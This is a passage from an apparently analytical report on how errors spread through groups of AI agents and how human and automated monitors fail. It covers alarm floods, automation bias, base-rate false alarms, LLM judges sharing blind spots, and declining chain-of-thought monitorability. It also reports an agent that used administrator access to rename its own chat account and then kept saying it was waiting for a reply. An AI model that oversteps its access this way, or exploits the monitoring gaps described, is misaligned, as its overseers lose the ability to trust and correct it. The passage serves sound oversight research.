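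With these values, a mesh of four agents that starts with one infected member would have about 52% infected after one round and 76% after two. The infected share roughly doubles at first, as in the earlier calculation of detection delay, but its growth then slows because few uninfected agents remain. A group this small cannot show whether an error would keep doubling among hundreds of agents.

In the model, a small error grows only if β × ρ exceeds δ, where ρ is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. In the four-agent mesh, every agent can pass a message to three others, so ρ is 3 and β × ρ is 1.11, far above the δ of 0.025. In a strict one-way chain, ρ is zero because the routes run out, so the condition is not met. But the fitted β for the chain was 0.92, so an error would very probably reach the next agent. An operator who relied on this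 condition could conclude that a chain was safe while an error travelled all the way down it.

In the star, the spread of an error depended heavily on where it started. When Xie and colleagues planted the error in the coordinator, infection reached 100% in both frameworks. When they planted it in a worker, infection was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If a star has one coordinator and three workers, and errors are equally likely to start at each agent, then at the LangGraph rates 77% of the expected infection would come from errors that start at the coordinator. An operator who can check only one agent's output should probably check the coordinator's.

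Xie and colleagues also tested the timing of a correction. A correction at step 2 came after one round of erroneous output on average, while a correction at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. This count of erroneous rounds would rise with delay almost by definition, and it doesn't show how much harder the late correction was.

### An error in one agent or in all of them

An error can spread widely among agents without doing much damage to the final answer. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested groups of agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen language models of different sizes and six arrangements of agents, including a pipeline, a vote, a debate and a mesh. In some runs they gave a factual error to one agent, and in others they put the same error in the input that all the agents shared.

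An error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the same error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The first case roughly corresponds to a cascade and the second to a common-cause failure. The local error presumably did less harm in this experiment because the other agents still had the correct information. An operator who watched only the messages between agents would not be checking the shared input, where the more damaging error entered.

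Xie and colleagues counted the agents that used a false statement, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. Xie and colleagues also introduced their false statement at the start of the work and presented it as an instruction rather than as one fact among several. Neither result gives a general rate for the harm that one error causes.

The arrangement of the agents still affected accuracy when all of them received the error. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement that sent answers back for revision. The largest model was the most accurate without errors but lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared input was wrong, so a more capable model can be just as dependent on what it receives.

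Yu and colleagues also tried to use measurements of single agents to predict how the error would spread. They ran each question with and without the error and recorded how much each agent's input and output changed. In a simplified version of their method, an agent that passes on half of a change has a response of 0.5. The effect along a route is the product of the responses on it, and the effects of separate routes add up. Suppose an agent with a response of 0.8 feeds two workers with responses of 0.5, and a final agent gives each worker a weight of 0.5. The effect along each route is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the total effect is 0.4.

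The full method uses matrices because one kind of error can cause another. It predicted which conditions were most sensitive with an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A method that ignored the routes reached 0.47. The scores measure how much the content changed, not the probability of a wrong answer. Still, the results suggest that mapping the connections makes a system's behaviour easier to predict.

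### When extra agents and checks help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, is the broadest comparison of agent arrangements. It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, tested with the same tools and a matched computing budget. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, planning in Minecraft and programming.

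| Arrangement | Who checks the work | Error amplification in traces | Average success | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody else | 1.0 | 46.6% | 0% |
| Independent agents | Nobody | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Decentralised | The agents, through debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
| Centralised | A coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator and other agents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |

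The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues report that amplification measured by failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks on average and single agents 53%, a ratio of 1.18. In their statistical model, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success.

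The figure of 17.2 also doesn't measure how errors spread from agent to agent, because the independent agents sent one another no messages. A program joined their outputs without comparing them, so nothing could correct a mistake. This arrangement, which had no links between agents, had the worst amplification. Adding links through which agents could check one another reduced it. This is evidence against the simple claim that more connections make a system less reliable.

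Checking reduced some errors more than others. Kim and colleagues found that systems with a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. With a coordinator, agents left out necessary earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But coordination also caused failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in the centralised system and 12.4% in the hybrid one, which had the most complicated rules.

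The effect of adding agents depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, average success rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a centralised group, because different agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In the Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the one before, success fell from 56.8% for one agent to 34.6% for the best group arrangement and 17.0% for independent agents. Across all tasks, the average effect of using a group was close to zero. Extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

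These comparisons kept the total computing budget fixed, so each agent in a group had less to use. A firm that pays for more computing could get better results. Two of the six task sets also had only 20 tasks per combination, which left the typical score uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model that solves more tasks alone might gain less from working in a group.

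Other studies find that hierarchy and limited contact can contain errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* summarises experiments in which groups with a supervisor withstood faulty agents better than groups of equals. In other experiments it summarises, a moderate number of links between agents worked best, because too few kept useful information from spreading and too many spread the errors.

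Kim and colleagues found the lowest error amplification in systems with a coordinator, while Xie and colleagues found that errors were most dangerous when they started at the coordinator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers an explanation for this apparent contradiction. A coordinator can contain a worker's mistake by comparing it with independent evidence, but it can also send one false premise to every worker or omit a worker's correct finding from its summary. A second check on the coordinator would help only if the checker saw the original evidence rather than the summary.

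Yu and colleagues tested a remedy of this kind by using their method to select one agent and retrieving documents for it. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than in groups with no retrieved documents, and the groups processed only 16% more text. The benefit came from new information rather than from another opinion, which might have repeated the agents' mistake.

### Why the visible error and its origin differ

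A failure often becomes visible long after the mistake that caused it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The run went wrong as follows:

1. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking up Alex Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner".
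2. It wrote a message addressed to Alex but sent it to a different colleague.
3. It continued as if Alex had received the question.
4. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.
5. The run ended after 22 minutes, with no code copied and the account still renamed.

A monitor that raised an alarm after ten turns of waiting would have saved 71 turns, but it would have flagged a slow reply. Someone who responded by sending a reminder would have written to the wrong person again. To find the origin of the problem, an investigator would have to go back to the renamed account, before anything was late and while every tool was working.

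Wang and colleagues treat the agent's decision to rename the account as the origin of the waiting, but the misdirected message is a more direct cause. Only a rerun could show whether the agent would have written to the right person if it had not changed the name. A repair that restored the agent's memory to an earlier point would not restore the account name, because the agent changed it in the company's system.

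Wang and colleagues studied 95 other failed runs, mostly of question-answering groups. In the two main sets, which made up 88 of those runs, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. The visible failure came after a further 67% of the run in the median case. This delay gave the agents time to correct the error, and in 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted it before the failure. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on the contradictory evidence. Either no agent mentioned it, or one acknowledged it and continued as before.

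An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents tried again or changed their plan in 34, but none of these new attempts or plans fully removed the original error. A typical group noticed that it was repeating itself and chose a new action, but kept the false belief that had caused the repetition. The AI Village agents that spent days looking for an invented contact list failed in much the same way.

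Like the published outage reports, the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct one another. A language model did the annotation, and no human checked a subset of its annotations for agreement. However, the results of each step refer to a specific place in the trace that readers can inspect.

The failure classes of Cemri and colleagues do not solve this problem, because they mostly describe the visible failure rather than its original cause. Wang and colleagues assigned the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them and an invented fact in another 16. The rest began with a garbled handover, a misread result or a defective task description. A check had failed in every run, but what the checker needed to examine depended on the original fault.

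### Naming the responsible agent and step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, introduced the standard test for identifying which agent in a group caused a failure, and at which step. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. For each run, people labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. A language model reads the trace of the run and tries to identify the same agent and step.

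The best method named the right agent in about 54% of cases but the right step in only about 14%, so someone who relied on it would usually repair the wrong step. Part of the gap arises because a run has more steps than agents. In the hand-built part of the dataset, the system had five agents and a run typically had about 33 steps, so a random guess would name the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 3% of the time.

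Zhang and colleagues found that the methods worked better across many failures than for a single one. In the hand-built runs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. An operator could use this result to decide which component to improve first. It would be much less useful to a customer who wants to know which supplier caused a particular loss.

The human labels are an imperfect standard. In 88 runs from Who&When, Wang and colleagues compared the step they identified as the origin of each failure with the labelled step. The two matched in 40 runs, while Wang and colleagues chose an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. Often the first plan already contained a false assumption, and an agent merely acted on it at the labelled step. A method scored against the labels could therefore be marked wrong for finding the earlier source.

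Some failures had a cause outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Four of those failures were labeled as the coordinator's fault and 21 as another agent's. An agent may have made a mistake earlier, but a test that allows only agents as answers cannot identify a fault in the software that connects them.

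Researchers have since tried to improve attribution by considering how changing a step would alter the outcome, either by reasoning it through or by replaying the run. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes two such methods. A2P guides a language model through the reasoning, and AgenTracer trains a smaller model on replayed runs and planted faults. According to the paper, attribution methods mostly rely on traces and do not explicitly use the map of which agents communicate with each other.

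Yu and colleagues did use that map in a different test, where they disabled one agent's function and looked for the agent whose performance had worsened more than the changes in its inputs could explain. This method located the fault in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose own behaviour had changed most. The false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 5%. In a related test, repairing only the agent the method selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% the groups achieved with nothing disabled.

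The 77% is not directly comparable with the Who&When scores. Yu and colleagues had to find a disabled agent rather than a mistaken step, and they could compare each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same question. After a real incident, an investigator has only the faulty run, unless the logs are complete enough to replay it without the fault.

### One owner who sees every message

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled every agent and could read everything the agents sent each other. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for cases like this, where one organisation has authority over every agent. They distinguish it from arrangements in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, and from open environments with no central authority. Attribution should be hardest where no one has the full trace, so the scores from these tests are probably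 better than an investigator could achieve across several firms.

Most of the runs had low stakes. In 92 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the experiments cannot show how a group behaves after one agent has paid a supplier or deleted a customer's records. Most of the groups were also small. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents in a side experiment, and with one model, performance peaked at seven agents.

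Xie, Kim, Yu and their colleagues varied the links between agents, but not how much of the trace an investigator could read. Their results are therefore good evidence that links affect errors, but weaker evidence that opacity and connectivity together make monitoring worse. A more direct test would also hide some messages from the investigator.

The Alex Turner run suggests what such a test might find. The trace contained both the renamed account and the message to the wrong colleague. If separate companies ran the agent and the chat service, and each kept only a partial log, the agent company might see an agent waiting for a reply while the chat company saw a strange name change. Neither would have an obvious reason to contact the other.

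## Studies of human and automated monitors under load

In the experiments with connected agents, investigators could study a complete trace for as long as they liked. A person monitoring a live system has to judge each action as it arrives, among thousands of ordinary ones. Psychologists and safety regulators have studied people in similar positions since the 1940s, mostly in radar, aviation and chemical plants. AI systems now do some of this monitoring. They don't get tired, but several of them can make the same mistakes.

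### Falling vigilance

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why the Royal Air Force's radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He described his main test in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. It moved one step a second, but 12 times in each half-hour it made a double step. Participants had to press a key when they noticed one. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later ones. People who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour breaks did not show this decline.

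Few real jobs are as monotonous as Mackworth's test, so the decline may be smaller in practice. But faults in a reliable system are much rarer than his double steps, which made up one movement in 150.

### Over-reliance on automation

People also watch less carefully when a machine is watching with them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two forms of this. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias means giving too much weight to a machine's advice, which leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag and to follow wrong recommendations. Both affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

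Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid did not report an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% followed it, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

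An imperfect aid can therefore make a person and an aid together perform worse than the person alone. Suppose a person working alone catches 97 faults out of 100, and an aid flags 90 of them. If the person kept watching as carefully as before, the pair would catch 99.7 on average. If the person instead catches only 59% of the ten that the aid misses, the pair catches about 96, slightly fewer than the person alone.

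### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. It followed hours of disturbance that began with a lightning storm. Liquid built up behind a shut valve that the control system showed as open, much as the indicator light had misled operators at Three Mile Island. Investigators for the British safety regulator found that the two operators at Milford Haven faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

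The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists excessive alarms among the causes because they made operators respond less effectively. The control screens also gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. In the 2003 blackout, by contrast, a software failure left operators without alarms.

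Many of the alarms at Milford Haven were probably accurate, since a real disturbance was spreading through connected equipment. The same could happen with connected AI systems. If a faulty document reader corrupts a loan application, monitors on the four later components may each raise an alarm that doesn't point to the document reader. Software could group the alarms by their likely origin, but only if someone has mapped which components affect which.

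### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Even a very accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, one of which is faulty, and its monitor catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal actions. The monitor will very probably flag the faulty action, but it will also flag about 100 normal ones.

| Faulty actions | True alarms per 10,000 actions | False alarms per 10,000 actions | Chance that an alarm is real |
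|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, staff spend more than eight hours finding each real fault. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time, so people learn from experience to ignore the monitor.

A monitor that caught every fault would not help much, because it would add only 0.01 true alarms per 10,000 actions. To make half the alarms real, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. They can usually reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more faults.

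A higher volume of actions increases the workload without changing these proportions. If the system takes ten times as many actions, the staff receive about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones. Connections can make alarms more informative, because faults that spread tend to set off clusters of alarms. Several alarms from linked components within a minute are better evidence of a real fault than a single alarm, provided the monitors are not all reacting to the same harmless event.

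### Overseeing an agent instead of a prediction

A loan officer who checks a credit score has one number to compare with the applicant's file. An AI agent is harder to oversee, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The overseer must follow the agent's plan, its choice of tools, the instructions it gives them and the changes it has already made. The agent produces this material faster than a person can read it, and some of its actions can't be undone. The overseer is often also the user, who wants to finish a task and sees each approval request as an interruption. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

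Mitchell and her co-authors go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people whose work has been automated lose the skills they need when the automation fails. Mitchell and her co-authors cite developers who describe drifting away from the code they are supposed to review. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

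This evidence supports the claim about fatigue better than the claim about lasting harm to skills. The paper is a position paper that relies partly on personal accounts. Its evidence of reduced brain connectivity comes from people who wrote essays with language models, which is a different task from supervising an agent. A direct test would compare how many errors the same reviewers caught before and after months of supervising agents.

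Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. They think clearer explanations and logs would help but would not solve the problem, because a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust.

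These studies suggest two ways to detect failing oversight. An organisation can check whether reviewers are spending less time on each decision while approving the same share. It can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors are the more direct test, because shorter reviews might only mean that reviewers have become more skilled or the work has become easier.

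Some of their remedies reduce the number of interruptions. For example, an agent can finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes for review at once. This helps the reviewer see how the changes fit together, but it also delays detection, so it suits a draft document better than a series of payments.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep detailed records of who checks what, which makes them some of the best evidence on how reviewers respond to a rising workload. Developers propose changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before someone merges them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a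 goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
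| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so the records do not show how much attention each change received.

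He and colleagues also found that the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its code through this kind of review.

### What flat merge and revert rates can mean

The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes also fell slightly. The merge rate is consistent with review still working despite the load, but also with reviewers no longer distinguishing good changes from bad ones.

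Suppose developers submit 100 changes, ten of them defective. A careful reviewer rejects eight defective changes and one good one, which leaves two defective changes among the 91 merged. A reviewer who rejects nine changes at random has the same 91% merge rate but merges about nine defective changes, more than four times as many.

Reverts should be more informative, because they happen when someone finds a problem after the merge. But a defect may take months to appear, and developers may fix it without reverting the original change. He and colleagues therefore also looked for bug fixes that the same author made in the same collection of code within one or two weeks of a change. More fixes followed AI-written changes than other changes, but so did more new features, by nearly the same amount. The developers who submitted the AI-written changes therefore seem to have been doing more work in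 general, rather than more repairs in particular.

Other findings also suggest that reviewers had not given up. After the company set its goal, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same authors in the same months. They took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold over the period, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

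They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out slower harm. That seems right. The records clearly show that human review covered less of the code, but not whether it became worse at finding defects. Better code or useful AI reviews could also have compensated for the lost human attention. The company could find out by planting defects, or by having experts review a random sample of merged changes without knowing who had approved them.

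Evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests made by people working with AI without any explicit review. People with little responsibility for the existing code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merge some changes without review skipped it for 69% of agent-written changes to tests but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes, so they may have been focusing their attention on riskier changes. For human-written changes, the rates of skipped review were between 8% and 14%.

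*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied pull requests reviewed by GitHub's AI tool, Copilot. At any given time, bot-written ones were about 21.5% less likely to be merged. Maintainers therefore weren't accepting everything, but this doesn't show that they rejected the right changes.

### The case for automated monitors

A person who spent one minute on each of 10,000 actions would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks. An automated monitor can check every action as it happens, which in a tightly coupled system can determine whether anyone intervenes in time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, which is why developers increasingly use language models to assess other models.

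An automated monitor can be useful even if it performs worse than a careful human. At the software company, 32% of pull requests eventually received no human review, so without an AI review these would often have had no review at all. But if the monitor passes every alarm to a person, false alarms remain a problem, and the staff may have more alarms to investigate than before.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

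Firms often use one language model to check another, hoping that models from different companies will have different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the collection that covered 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is the figure Reid and colleagues cite. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In the other collection, which covered 349 models and had more options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

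Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, so a buyer who used both would have gained almost no diversity. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

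Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models are after allowing for their accuracy. Their measure takes the agreement observed between the models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that this difference could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has four wrong options. If their answers were independent, they would agree on about 65% of questions: 64% where both were right and 1% where both chose the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 82.5%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

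The researchers then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but the relationship remained significant for every judge after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that makes the same mistake as the other model marks the wrong answer as correct.

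Both papers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, but errors in the answer keys may explain part of this trend. Both used questions from a test called MMLU or a harder version of it, and Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the original MMLU questions contained errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. This matters most for accurate models because they make fewer real mistakes. The judges date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

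The important number for monitoring is how often two monitors miss the same fault. If each misses a share *m* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss a share m² + r × m × (1 − m). The following results are for 1,000 faults with *m* at 10%.

| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 64 |
| 1 | 100 |

Neither paper measured this correlation for monitors looking for faults in agents' actions. The 60% figure can't be used in its place, because it covers only questions that both models answered wrongly. Adding more monitors of the same kind also helps only up to a point, because if 5% of faults are invisible to all of them, even 100 monitors will miss that 5%.

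Shared errors also make it harder to filter out false alarms. Suppose a firm sends the 100 false alarms from the earlier example to a second monitor, which also wrongly flags 1% of normal actions. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it dismisses 99 of the false alarms, and about half of the remaining alarms are real, although the two monitors together catch only 98% of faults. If the second monitor makes the same errors as the first, it confirms all 100 false alarms.

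A human reviewer who is less accurate than an AI model can still be a useful second check if the two make different mistakes. Automation bias makes this less likely, because a person who sees the AI's verdict first tends to repeat its errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This takes more time per decision, so a busy team may only be able to do it for a sample of cases or for the actions that are hardest to undo.

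## Surveys of deployed AI and its monitoring

Surveys of AI products in everyday use can show how opaque or connected those products are, which experiments with small groups of agents cannot. Most of these surveys describe the products at a single date, so they cannot show a trend.

### What developers disclose about their agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents that the public could use at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that could carry out general tasks with little supervision and needed no programming skills. Each agent also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. They then looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, such as its release date, its tools and how a user can stop it.

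They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Most of the gaps were in the eight fields per agent that covered safety, including safety tests and protections against harmful actions. Of these 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Agents for businesses had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

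Other fields in the Index bear on the four steps of monitoring:

| Step | What the Index found among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Recording | 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users who reach a usage limit. |
| Interpreting | 10 show detailed traces that include the model's reasoning, and 6 show only a summary of the reasoning. |
| Attributing | 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only 7 publish stable identifiers that a website can check. |
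| Intervening | 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent. Another 4 act autonomously with no documented way to stop them. |

An empty field means Staufer and colleagues found no public information. A developer may monitor its agents closely without saying so, and a business customer may learn more under its contract. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers offered substantive comments. The counts therefore describe what is visible to outsiders, such as a regulator with no power to demand records or a shop whose website an agent visits.

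An online shop can have trouble tracing orders to an AI agent, because six of the 30 agents surveyed present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. If one of them placed 500 mistaken orders, the shop might start by looking for a fraudster or a fault in its own software. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

Users of Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, two agents that operate a web browser, could not easily intervene in a task until the agent finished it. Some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not individually, so stopping a faulty agent also interrupts the others.

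How much developers disclose is partly their choice. The researchers found information on all eight safety fields for Claude Code but on only one for Manus, although both are the same category of agent. The technology alone can't easily explain such a large difference between similar products.

### Whether opacity is growing

The Index shows how little developers disclosed at the end of 2025, but not whether they disclosed less than before. An earlier edition, covering 2024, used broader criteria and different fields. It also included agents from academic groups, which had answered the researchers' questions more often than companies had. Both editions found serious gaps in safety information, but any difference between their findings could be due to the different selection of agents.

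The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

Neither change in score reflects only a change in how much companies disclose. The 2023 and 2024 rounds used the same 100 indicators, but in 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of collecting public information themselves, and some developers disclosed facts for the first time. For 2025, the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The 18-point fall therefore reflects these revisions and additions as well as any real loss of disclosure. A fairer comparison would use only the companies in both rounds and the indicators that stayed the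 same.

The gap between companies was also much larger than the change in the average. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A firm that wants to know more about the AI it buys would gain more by changing supplier than it lost from the general decline.

Developers can read the text that a model writes while working through a problem, often called a chain of thought, for signs of a bad plan before the model acts. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, which is another sign of growing opacity. This comes closer to showing a trend than the Agent Index does, because it compares one developer's models over time. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and other developers' models may have changed differently.

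If written reasoning does become harder to monitor, then to keep it readable, developers may have to release slightly weaker models or spend more to run them. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction of this "monitorability tax" by Baker and co-authors. A developer that accepted the tax would be at a disadvantage against one that did not. Customers might not notice which developers had kept the reasoning readable, since most of the 30 agents in the Index do not show it to users in full.

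These sources suggest that opacity grew between 2024 and 2026, but they do not establish it. They also measure different kinds of opacity. A company can publish more about its training data while its model's reasoning becomes harder to follow, so an operator needs to know which kind has changed.

### How connected deployed agents are

Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an agent use tools from many suppliers without a custom connection to each. Only six support Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging tasks and messages with other agents, and all six are business products. Support for a protocol doesn't show whether customers have used it to make a connection.

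Nearly all the agents, except those from Chinese developers, also rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Staufer and colleagues point out that an outage, a price rise or a decline in a model's safety could affect many products at once. They also see an advantage, because evaluators can concentrate on a few models. Nine of the agents let customers choose between model providers, which helps during an outage. But switching changes how the agent behaves, so its monitors may need a new baseline for what is normal.

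The Index counts products rather than users or transactions, so it cannot show how much work would stop if one model failed. But it does include a product, HubSpot's Breeze, in which shared models and limited visibility occur together. Breeze lets businesses build agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot and the customer each control part of an agent and have only a partial view of the rest. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which the customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the model works.

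*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, shows that action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, with perception and reasoning tools making up the rest. Action tools let an agent change something outside itself, for example by editing a file or making a payment. Their growth makes links between systems stronger as well as more common, because agents can now damage files that they could otherwise only read.

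The figures have weaknesses. The researchers tracked downloads from a public software library and did not observe whether agents called the tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, so the starting share comes from a month when few tools existed. About 90% of the use was in software and IT, so the rise may reflect changes in programming more than in banking or health care.

The same study found that AI helped write 62% of the new programs offering MCP tools in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Claude Code helped write 69% of the AI-assisted programs. If a coding agent tends to make a particular mistake, many unconnected tools could contain it, which could lead to a common-cause failure.

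In consultations covering online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. The firms typically had several agents, but the researchers knew of none that had linked agents from different business functions through an explicit protocol.

The researchers describe two common kinds of deployment. In one, staff use agents for work that a person or a program can check afterwards, such as writing code or investigating a question. In the other, agents deal with customers and have narrower jobs, such as extracting facts from submitted documents. Some customer-service systems pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives the whole original query. Misunderstandings are therefore unlikely to spread as they did through the experimental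 groups.

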